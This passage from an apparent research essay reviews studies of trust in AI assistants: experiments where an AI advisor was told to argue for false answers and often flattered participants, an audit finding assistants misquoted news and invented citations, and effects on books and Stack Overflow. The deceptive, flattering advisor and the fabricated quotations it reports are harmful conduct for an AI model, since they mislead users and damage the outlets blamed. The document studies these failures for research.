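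Participants without feedback were still less persuaded by bad arguments. In the second experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations, 83% adopted a helpful advisor's answer and 53% an unhelpful one's. The difference already appeared in the first conversation, so it can't have come from the advisor's record. People found false claims harder to accept on questions they felt sure about. They then followed the same advisor in the fifth conversation as readily as everyone else did.

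So people could reject an answer without concluding that the advisor was unreliable. Some may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to blame the advisor. Participants in the second experiment later estimated that the unhelpful advisor had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but their decisions had not reflected this. A survey of their opinions alone would have overstated how much they had learned.

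Outside the laboratory, feedback on an assistant's advice varies widely. A programmer who pastes in faulty code often sees an error message within seconds. Advice about a diet or an investment may take years to prove wrong, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. A rejected job application doesn't show whether the assistant's advice on the cover letter was at fault, and some questions about history or a quarrel with a friend will never be settled. People could therefore learn how much to trust an assistant's code without learning how much to trust its advice on life. Some design measures, such as checking answers against outside sources as they appear, could supply the missing feedback.

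People also couldn't tell from feedback why the advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had used the unhelpful advisor rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the AI to deceive. The difference matters because someone who thinks an assistant is merely ignorant about physics may keep trusting it about shopping, which would be unwise if a shop had set it up to push certain products.

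### Confidence and flattery

Confidence gave people some protection against false advice. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI disagreed with a participant and its record could not have biased the result. They estimated that participants with a correct answer would switch to the false one 82% of the time if they were 50% confident, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Participants who started with a wrong answer were easy to correct at either level. The AI was barely more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if people were unsure, but about 17 percentage points more persuasive if they were very sure.

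This protection is limited because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants gave only about a fifth of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability started out more accurate but were no more resistant. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly more resistant, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. That may be because resisting meant working through a fluent argument instead of accepting it.

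The researchers also used an AI model to classify the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked to success. Participants might have received more compliments once they began to agree, so the researchers looked at the advisor's opening message alone and accounted for what the participant had just written. Flattery in that message was still associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success.

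The experiments didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. It may also not be essential to persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations. GPT-5, used in the fourth, did so in only 8% and was still very persuasive. GPT-5 used mathematical arguments in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisors, but these arguments weren't clearly linked to success.

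Some false answers were too hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day 10 size. The answer is day 9, because it doubles once more after that. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, compared with only 4% across all conversations with an AI advisor. A user who works through an argument step by step can therefore expose some errors, but only on questions that can be worked through that way.

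### How far the experiments resemble everyday use

The finding that people ignore a bad record when they get no feedback comes only from students at one university, with an average age of 21. The online adults in the fourth experiment all received feedback. Five short conversations in one session are also a poor substitute for months of use, when people might pick up weaker clues. The researchers paid nobody for correct answers, so people may have deferred to the advisor because nothing depended on the result.

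The advisor was unusual too. Ordinary assistants are often right and are rarely designed to mislead. Users of an assistant that is right nine times out of ten see fewer errors, so they would probably take longer to learn how far to trust it. But trusting it blindly would also do far less harm than blindly trusting Jones's unhelpful advisor.

Participants could end a conversation early, but they couldn't switch to another advisor or look up the answer, and the researchers excluded those who admitted doing so. Readers in the SZ experiment, by contrast, could turn to a newspaper they already trusted when they began to worry about fakes, and a person at home can open a second source or stop using the assistant. Jones's results show how people decide when they can choose only between the advisor's answer and their own. They don't show whether people would stop using an assistant, and they probably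 overstate how often people would act on bad advice.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted in December 2024 and early January 2025. Of the 187 who used AI assistants, about two thirds said they had come across hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are false. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss.

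Unchanged trust doesn't always mean that people failed to learn from errors. Some had been sceptical from the start, so an error only confirmed what they expected. Others had never noticed a hallucination, though one of them admitted they might have been affected without knowing it. The survey can't distinguish people who had nothing to learn from people who missed the errors.

Some respondents lost trust while filling in the questionnaire, which included an example of a hallucination. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." This person had presumably received some false summaries before without knowing it. Being shown one error changed their view of all the earlier answers, which fits Jones's finding that people need somebody else to reveal the mistakes.

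About one in nine users said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One user trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. This is a sensible rule for when to check, but it works only if people actually check. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

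Ryser's respondents reported their own loss of trust, which may not have changed what they do. In Jones's first experiment, people called an advisor unreliable but still followed its advice. Ryser's respondents were also recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages don't show how the wider public responds to errors.

### Whether lost trust comes back

Jones's participants had their last conversation just as some advisors with a perfect record made their first mistake, so the experiments can't show what people do afterward. Dietvorst's participants made a single choice that covered all ten forecasts, so they couldn't return to the model later. To test whether trust recovers, an experiment would need to follow the same people while an assistant performs badly and then improves.

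In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why an aid could err restored people's trust in it, which suggests that explanations might help. A company could use this honestly, for instance by telling users that its assistant often gets dates wrong but rarely makes mistakes in grammar. But the explanation also restored trust in unreliable aids, so it can restore trust that a system doesn't deserve.

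Distrust may also be harder to correct than trust, because people who stop using an assistant no longer see its right answers or find out whether later versions are better. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and users leave after the first error they notice. If they notice every error, about 65% of them will have left after ten questions. If they notice only one error in four, about 22% will have left. People who don't notice errors make up a growing share of those who stay, so a company that judged its assistant by how satisfied its remaining users were would overestimate its quality.

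## AI answers built on other people's reporting: errors, citations and blame

When somebody asks an AI assistant about the news, the assistant often searches the web and writes an answer from what newspapers and broadcasters have published. It summarises a story after the newsroom has checked and edited it, so nobody in the newsroom sees the version the reader gets. If the summary is wrong but names the newsroom as its source, the reader can't easily tell whether the newsroom or the assistant made the mistake.

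### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to measure how often AI assistants' answers about the news go wrong. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. In all, 271 journalists scored more than 3,000 answers.

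Thirty of the questions were the same everywhere, and the main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to these. The organisers chose questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and didn't try to trick the assistants. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block for the test.

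The journalists didn't know which assistant had written which answer. They checked whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They also checked whether the answer attributed opinions to the broadcaster that weren't in its reporting, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant issue with accuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader. The headline figure includes every answer with a significant issue on at least one point.

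By that measure, 45% of the answers had a significant issue. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes answers with no link to any particular article. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% gave too little context. Some answers had several of these faults. Including minor issues, the total rises to 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Quotations (only answers that contain them) |
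|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

Gemini raised the 45% figure considerably, because it wrote a quarter of the answers but accounted for 57% of the significant sourcing problems. Among the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant issue of any kind and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. The four assistants' rates of significant accuracy problems were much closer, ranging from 18% to 22%.

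Some of the mistakes were easy to spot. Copilot stated in one answer that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025. Other mistakes were hard to notice without checking the source. Perplexity's account of a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham contained three quotations, but two appeared nowhere in the cited BBC articles and the third was reworded. ChatGPT told users of the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events, and found that climate change had affected 25 of them. Both numbers in ChatGPT's answer were correct, but they would have led a reader to think that climate change rarely affects extreme weather.

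Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", references that give an impression of research but don't support the claim beside them. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including one about abolishing first-class train seats and another about a 2012 mumps outbreak. Some links led to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a divisive subject would think NRK had quietly deleted an article.

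Many of the errors appeared under a broadcaster's name. Of the answers that cited a participating broadcaster, 15% seriously misreported what it had published. Gemini described the Swedish broadcaster SVT as a critic of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported other people's criticism. Public broadcasters have a duty to be impartial, so an opinion falsely attributed to one could hurt it more than a wrong date.

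### How far to trust the audit

The judges worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers. The EBU is pressing regulators to act against AI companies and wants those companies to link more prominently to its members' articles. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names could stop a journalist from favouring one over another, but not from judging all of them too harshly.

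As a precaution, teams at each broadcaster rechecked whether the evidence for every significant issue was clear, and the EBU published dozens of examples that outsiders can check. The accuracy figure of 20% is also less exposed to bias than the overall 45%, because questions such as whether Francis was pope in May 2025 have factual answers, while how much context a reader needs is partly a matter of taste. Even so, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another. Assistants may be worse in some languages, but the EBU acknowledges that journalists probably also applied the scale differently.

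A bigger gap is that nobody scored human writing in the same way, though the EBU notes that all media organisations sometimes make such errors. If journalists had also scored short human-written answers, without knowing which were which, the audit could have shown how much accuracy a reader loses by asking an assistant. The audit shows that assistants often got the news wrong in mid-2025, but not how they compared with what people would otherwise have read.

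Ordinary users seldom ask an assistant to use a particular broadcaster's reporting, so that request may also have distorted the results. In 54% of its answers, Gemini attributed claims to sources in a way that was false or impossible to verify, for instance by writing "according to" a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to the request by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. If so, the 72% figure for Gemini overstates its sourcing problems in everyday use.

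The test was also easier because the organisers had to settle the questions well in advance, so few concerned events that were still unfolding, which assistants find hardest. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Researchers who don't sell news have also found poor sourcing. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reviews several such tests. In one, a journalism research centre at Columbia University asked ChatGPT's search tool to trace quotations to their sources, and the tool was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In another, which clinicians helped to validate, sources didn't support about 30% of the individual claims made by even one of the best systems. So the broadcasters' rivalry with AI companies probably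 doesn't explain most of the sourcing problems they reported.

### Newer assistants

The audit tested older versions of the assistants. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and both companies have since released much stronger models. The assistants were already improving. Between the BBC's own similar test in December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers to its questions with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance because the BBC scored only 362 answers the first time and 237 the second. The first test also used paid versions of some assistants, so the comparison may understate how much the technology had improved.

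The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's article on the EBU's campaign for AI rules, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still used the 2025 figures.

Smaller tests from 2026 had mixed results. In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how chatbots and search engines handle false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One loaded question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had shelled it and pro-Kremlin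 accounts had blamed Ukraine. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

NPR took part in the EBU audit and competes with chatbots as much as any other broadcaster, so its finding in their favour is fairly convincing. But recognising a well-known piece of propaganda is a different skill from summarising an article faithfully, and assistants may have improved much more at one than at the other. The search summaries' poor results also matter because the EBU audit left them out. In mid-2025, Google often didn't produce a summary for questions about current news.

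Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got worse results that same month when it asked chatbots about faked content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published articles about it. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes research in which chatbots got facts right but judged context so poorly that they lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Together these tests suggest that plain factual errors have become rarer while misleading framing persists. None of them repeats the EBU's questions and scoring, though, so they don't measure how far the 45% has fallen.

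### Why people trust an answer with citations

An answer that cites sources should be more reliable than one that doesn't, if the sources support it. But Aral and colleagues warn that even wrong or invented citations raise people's trust. Their evidence is an earlier experiment by two of the three researchers, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025).

Li and Aral recruited a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read results for nine searches on public questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Some participants saw it presented as an AI answer, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Some of those who saw an AI answer also got references with clickable links. The researchers randomly varied whether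 these references were valid or were broken, wrong or made up.

After each search, participants rated whether the answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and how willing they were to share it with a friend. On average, people trusted the text somewhat less when they thought AI had produced it, though this result was weaker than the others and did not hold in one of the researchers' checks. Adding references to an AI answer raised both trust and willingness to share, and invalid references raised them as much as valid ones did.

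The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and among people who had never worked in technology. People who often used generative AI were about as susceptible as those who didn't, which fits the earlier finding that people learn little from using an assistant unless they find out when it was wrong. References clearly raised trust for three of the nine searches (AI and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and policies against inflation) but not for vaccines, climate change or gun control. Perhaps people rely less on references when they already have firm views, but the researchers did not test that.

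Li and Aral changed only the references and left the text of the answers alone, so participants who saw false references were not reading less accurate answers. The experiment shows that people can't tell good references from bad ones, or don't try to. That is slightly narrower than the conclusion Aral and colleagues draw from it, that such designs can increase trust in inaccurate information. It seems likely that a false reference would also make a false answer more convincing, but testing this would require false answers.

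Even readers who don't check references can reasonably trust an answer more for having them, if answers with links are right more often than answers without. But a language model can easily produce a plausible reference whether or not it has a source, so references, like polished writing, have become a weaker sign of care.

A second experiment produced a similar result. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let people ask a commercial chatbot questions and showed them its answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Participants chose whether to check, so checking may have lowered their trust by exposing irrelevant citations, or more suspicious people may have been more likely to check.

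### Does it matter which outlet the answer names?

Li and Aral compared answers with and without references, and answers with valid and invalid references. They didn't test whether citing a trusted newspaper raises trust more than citing an unknown website. A July 2026 survey is relevant to this question, but a trade body with a stake in the result sponsored it.

The AOP, which represents British online publishers, sponsored a survey of 1,000 people in the UK by the polling company Ipsos. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. Reeves concludes that respected publishers make AI answers much more credible, and that AI companies give them too little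 in return.

The figures show that people who trust an answer's sources also tend to trust the answer, but Reeves describes this correlation as cause and effect. Some people tend to trust most things and others very few, which alone would make the two rise together. People may also have thought of different kinds of answers. Someone picturing an article from a newspaper they despise may have imagined a claim they would reject wherever they read it. Publishers who want AI companies to pay for their work would like Reeves to be right, though that is no reason to dismiss the figures.

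A better test would show everyone the same answer and randomly vary the name of the outlet. The name would probably have some effect, since even made-up references raise trust, but I would be surprised if the difference between a neutral name and a trusted one were anywhere near 65 percentage points.

A trusted outlet's name may make an AI answer more convincing, but this helps readers only when the answer reports the outlet's work correctly. Readers who trust the BBC have good reason to rely on what it published, but less reason to rely on an assistant's version of it.

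### How rarely people open the sources

A reader could find out by opening the article, but few seem to do so. Aral and colleagues cite a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of American Google searches. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared above the results, and in 15% when there was none.

The 8% counts clicks on the ordinary results, not on the links inside the summary, so it doesn't directly measure how often people check a summary's sources. It does show that most people who see a summary don't read the pages listed below it.

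It is harder to say how much of the gap the summaries caused, because Google shows them much more often for some kinds of search than for others. In the seven countries that already had AI summaries in 2024, including the United States, Aral and colleagues found them in 2025 on 74% of searches phrased as questions but only 15% of searches for a particular website. Someone looking for their bank's website nearly always has to click, while someone asking when the clocks change may not need to, even without a summary.

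An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all searches are questions and half are for a particular website, and people click a result in 5% of the question searches and 20% of the others, whether or not they see a summary. With the percentages above, people would click in about 8% of searches with a summary and 16% of searches without one. That is almost exactly the gap Pew found, even though the summaries in this example have no effect. Real searches are more varied, and summaries very probably do discourage some clicks, but Aral and colleagues are right to call the finding an association.

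In Li and Aral's randomized experiment, people who saw an AI answer clicked more than those who saw ordinary search results, and adding references increased clicks further. So links do lead to some checking. But participants were completing a set task, and people at home are usually in more of a hurry. The participants who trusted the AI answers most also spent the least time on them.

People's own accounts also suggest that checking is uncommon. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), an earlier article on the AOP's research, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

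Reading only the summary is often sensible. Aral and colleagues describe two experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed for a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Thorough checking takes longer than ordinary readers will spend to find out how many people died in an earthquake. Some of the EBU's journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, partly because the sources were so hard to match to the claims.

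### Who gets the blame

In a May 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults by the BBC and Ipsos, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Just over a third of adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. The BBC and Ipsos published the results alongside the audit as *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, and the EBU's report summarises the main findings.

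The wording of the first result varies. The foreword to the EBU's report says these people "completely" trust AI summaries, while the press text in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* says only that they trust them. Complete trust was clearly unwarranted in mid-2025, when about a fifth of the assistants' answers had serious accuracy problems. It is harder to judge whether ordinary trust was warranted, because it can include some doubt.

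People held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible for errors. According to the BBC's researchers, those who blamed the outlet reasoned that if a trusted source's name is on the answer, "you should protect how your work is represented". Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* warns that an error in an AI summary can reduce confidence in the outlet named beside it.

The 42% is what people predicted about themselves, so it doesn't show that they would remember the error a week later or stop reading the outlet. The question also raised the possibility of blaming the BBC, which might not occur to people who came across a mistake on their own. An experiment could settle this by showing people a real error in an AI answer, with or without an outlet's name, and then measuring how much they trust and read the outlet. It should measure both because, as the SZ experiment showed, trust and reading can move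 in opposite directions.

If people would act as they say, this is spillover, and how unfair it is depends on how often the outlet caused the error. Suppose an outlet makes a serious error in 2% of its stories, and an assistant adds one to 15% of the answers it bases on them, the rate in the audit. About 17% of the answers would then contain a serious error, and the outlet would have caused roughly one in eight of those. A reader who finds an error should therefore lose a little trust in the outlet and much more in the assistant.

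As assistants improved, the outlet's share of the errors would grow. If the assistant added a serious error to only 3% of its answers, the outlet would be responsible for about two in five of the remaining errors. There would be far fewer errors, but it would be more reasonable to blame the outlet for any one of them.

Opening the cited article would normally show whether the AI or the outlet made the mistake. The fewer readers do this, the more AI errors will be blamed on outlets that reported the story correctly. Readers who don't check trust the answer too much because it names the outlet, then unfairly lose trust in the outlet when the answer turns out to be wrong.

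### Why the outlet can't correct the answer

A newspaper that prints a mistake can publish a correction where its readers will see it, but it can't do the same for an assistant's mistake. The assistant writes a new answer for each user, usually in a private conversation, so the newspaper doesn't know who received the wrong version or even that it exists. Publishing the truth more prominently may not help either, since Full Fact had already written about some of the false claims that chatbots later repeated.

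Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained in July 2026 that AI companies come between newsrooms and audiences and hide the bylines and editorial principles that make journalism accountable, Advanced Television reported. He has an interest in saying so, but his complaint fits the model behind the SZ experiment, in which a good newspaper's advantage comes from filtering. The newspaper can't filter out errors that an assistant adds after publication, so it loses much of that advantage among readers who see its reporting only through an assistant.

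The arrangement also weakens the AI company's reason to fix the problem. Citing a trusted outlet makes the company's answers more convincing, and the outlet takes part of the blame when an answer is wrong. The company still has something to lose, because people can quickly turn against a machine when they notice its errors.

News outlets can try to keep their work out of AI answers. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from using its content. The Guardian, by contrast, has licensing agreements with firms that own AI products. Blocking protects the BBC from being misquoted in ChatGPT's answers, as long as OpenAI respects the block. But it also removes Britain's most popular and trusted news source from the country's most widely used AI tool, so people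 who ask ChatGPT about the news get answers based on other outlets' reporting.

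## Amazon books and Stack Overflow: do people leave?

Subscribers to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, who already trusted their newspaper, were less likely to cancel after a quiz about AI fakes. Someone choosing a book by an unknown author, or taking a stranger's coding advice, has no such trust. If much of what a site offers is poor, people might stop using it. A well-known economic theory predicts that the good suppliers will leave as well.

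### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His main example was the used car market, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (American slang for one that keeps breaking down) but the buyer doesn't.

The same thing could happen to books. Suppose readers value a good book at 10 and a worthless one at 0, can't tell them apart before buying, and good authors need a price of at least 6. If 20% of books are worthless, readers will pay the average value, 8, and good authors will keep writing. Once more than 40% are worthless, readers will pay less than 6 and good authors will withdraw. Only worthless books will remain, and nobody will pay for those. The market will collapse even though readers would have paid 6 or more for a book they knew was good.

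The collapse can start earlier if some good authors need a higher price than others. An example is a market with 60 good authors, of whom 20 need a price of 4, 20 need 6 and 20 need 8, and 35 worthless books, or 37% of the total.

| Good books on sale | Worthless books on sale | What readers offer | Who then withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 6.3 | Authors who need 8 |
| 40 | 35 | 5.3 | Authors who need 6 |
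| 20 | 35 | 3.6 | Authors who need 4 |
| 0 | 35 | 0 | – |

Each time authors withdraw their books, the average quality of the remaining books falls, so buyers offer less and more authors withdraw. If there were only 20 worthless books, the authors who need 8 would still leave, but the price would settle at about 6.7 and the others would stay.

The price readers will pay depends on how many books they believe are worthless, so a scare about AI could have the same effect as a flood of AI books. Most markets survive because buyers have some way to check what they are buying.

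An author's reputation helps because readers who enjoyed the author's last three books will pay close to 10 for the next one, however bad other authors' books are. Reviews help by exposing some of the bad books. If half of all books are worthless, readers offer 5 for a book. If reviews expose half of the worthless ones, readers can offer about 6.7 for any book that remains, which is enough for the good authors to stay.

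Refunds can help even more. Suppose readers can return a worthless book for the full price, but doing so takes trouble that they value at 1. When half of all books are worthless, it would still make sense for them to pay up to 9. Good authors would stay until 80% of books were worthless, compared with 40% without refunds.

Amazon has famous authors, reviews and refunds, so Akerlof's model gives little reason to expect its whole book market to collapse. New authors are more exposed because they have neither a reputation nor reviews. Reviews and refunds depend on readers noticing that a book is bad. A reader may never find out that a guide to medicinal herbs has photographs of the wrong plants. Similarly, the students who discussed physics with a bad AI advisor didn't learn to distrust it until somebody told them the answers.

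### How often reviewers suspect AI

In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), independent researcher Victor Dibia looked for signs that Amazon customers suspect AI authorship without being prompted. In late February and early March 2026, Dibia collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 bestsellers on Amazon's US site. The books came from eight categories, three of them about AI.

The AI model GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 on how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted the reviews that scored 5 or more. The model was instructed not to give a high score merely because a book was about AI. A second model rescored a sample and gave the same score 99% of the time. Dibia also scored 50 reviews by hand and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on only one.

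| Category | Critical reviews | Reviews suspecting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

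Even 38 is slightly too high, because neither self-help review mentions AI authorship. One dates from 2018, when the reviewer can only have suspected a human ghostwriter.

The 4.4% is also a share of critical reviews, not of all reviews or all buyers. Dibia selected the reviews that Amazon customers had voted most helpful and deliberately included many with one star. These reviews show what shoppers see when they open the complaints. The share of all buyers who suspect AI could be much lower, or it could be higher, since people who suspect a book was machine-written may return it without writing a review.

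### What makes them suspicious

Reviewers rarely pointed to anything that would prove AI was involved. Of the 36 reviews that alleged AI authorship, eight mainly cited writing style, seven shallow content and four poor writing, while seven gave no evidence. Only four cited AI output visible in the book, such as odd pictures in a colouring book, and three doubted that the author existed. Compared with other critical reviewers, those who suspected AI complained much more about thin content and bad presentation and less about misleading titles or damaged copies.

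So "AI-generated" is partly a new way of calling a book bad. Two reviewers used it for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. All six accusations in computer security were about study guides for certification exams, which tend to sound formulaic whoever writes them because they follow the exam's published objectives.

Dibia thinks a book's subject also matters. When reviewers complained strongly of shallow content, they blamed AI in 13.0% of reviews of books about AI, compared with 4.4% for books on gardening, history and self-help. Reading about AI may make people more likely to think of it as the explanation. But all 13 accusations in the generative AI category concerned three books, with titles such as *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, and AI may well have written parts of them. In the other two AI categories, reviewers suspected AI in about 3% of critical reviews, almost the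 same as in the three non-technical categories. If the subject alone made readers suspicious, books in those two AI categories should have drawn more accusations too.

A single accusation is therefore weak evidence, but several can be stronger. Eight books each drew accusations from at least two reviewers, and for four of them the reviewers also cited concrete evidence, such as an author nobody could trace. Dibia suggests that a platform should warn shoppers only when independent reviewers agree and cite this kind of evidence. That would protect most authors whose only fault is a dull style.

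### Ratings, sales and human authors

Shoppers who look only at the star rating would miss most of this suspicion. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* had an average of 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews and ranked second in its category, although nine of its 18 most prominent critical reviews said or implied that AI had written it. Many buyers may have liked the book or not cared who wrote it. Unlike Akerlof's bad books, which are worthless to everyone, a real book can disappoint some readers and still have value for others.

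Dibia also found no sign that suspicion hurt a book's sales rank. The median rank was 5.5 for books with at least one accusation and 7.0 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. But every book in the study was a bestseller, so a book that lost its buyers because of such accusations would not have been in the sample. Popular books also attract more critical reviews, and so more accusations, which could hide a modest loss of sales.

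Human authors may be losing out anyway. Dibia cites work by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel showing that the number of books released each month tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI text. Dibia also cites a study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues matched 14,419 self-published novels with Amazon sales records. Books with a lot of detected AI text, none of which disclosed using AI, sold in commercial quantities and took top positions from books with no detected AI text.

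This looks more like ordinary competition than a market for lemons. In Akerlof's model, good authors would leave because wary buyers wouldn't pay enough for any book. Amazon's buyers seem either not wary enough to avoid AI books or happy enough with them, and authors who lose sales are losing them to cheaper rivals. Human authors could stop writing for a living even if every reader kept shopping there.

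Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors who use its self-publishing service to tell the company about AI-generated content, but it doesn't tell shoppers. Telling them might not help everyone. In a mathematical model from *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), requiring creators to disclose AI use benefits a platform only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make, and even then creators as a group earn less.

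### Suspicion where people and machines mix

Hiding the origin of books may hurt human authors too. In the Airbnb experiment, which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2019, people trusted a profile less for seeming AI-written only when they thought human and AI profiles were mixed together. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner* that pass for humans.

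One possible reason is that readers compare hosts. A reader may take a host's use of AI as a sign that the host couldn't be bothered if only some hosts use it, but not if they all do. As Dibia points out, Amazon is a mixed market of this kind, and its shoppers have no reliable way to check who wrote a book.

Readers can then suspect authors who wrote every word themselves, and those authors have no easy way to prove they didn't use AI. In experiments that Dibia cites, people recognised AI-written descriptions of a person only 50% to 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Suppose 700 of 1,000 books are by people and 300 are by AI, and readers suspect 5% of each. They would suspect 35 human books and 15 AI books, so 70% of their suspicions would be wrong.

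People who use AI models for writing every day, however, can recognise AI-written articles quite accurately, according to another study that Dibia cites. They probably also buy more books about AI than most people do, so accusations that those books are AI-written may be right more often than the same accusations against a gardening guide.

### Stack Overflow bans AI answers

Stack Overflow, launched in 2008, is a site where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. People who answer earn reputation points instead of money. Within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, users began posting large numbers of its answers. Stack Overflow banned these answers in early December, explaining that they were wrong too often but usually looked right, and that people could produce them faster than volunteers could check them.

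Stack Overflow banned AI answers to protect the site's trustworthiness by keeping bad answers out, as refunds and reviews do for books. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the site enforced the ban imperfectly. But the ban came so early that nobody can observe what the site would have been like without it.

### How far activity fell

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, found that activity on Stack Overflow still fell sharply, from about 60,000 weekly questions and answers before ChatGPT's release to 40,000 six months later. To separate ChatGPT's effect from general trends, they compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at, and two were Russian and Chinese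 programming sites, whose users had no official access to it. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% on average, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023.

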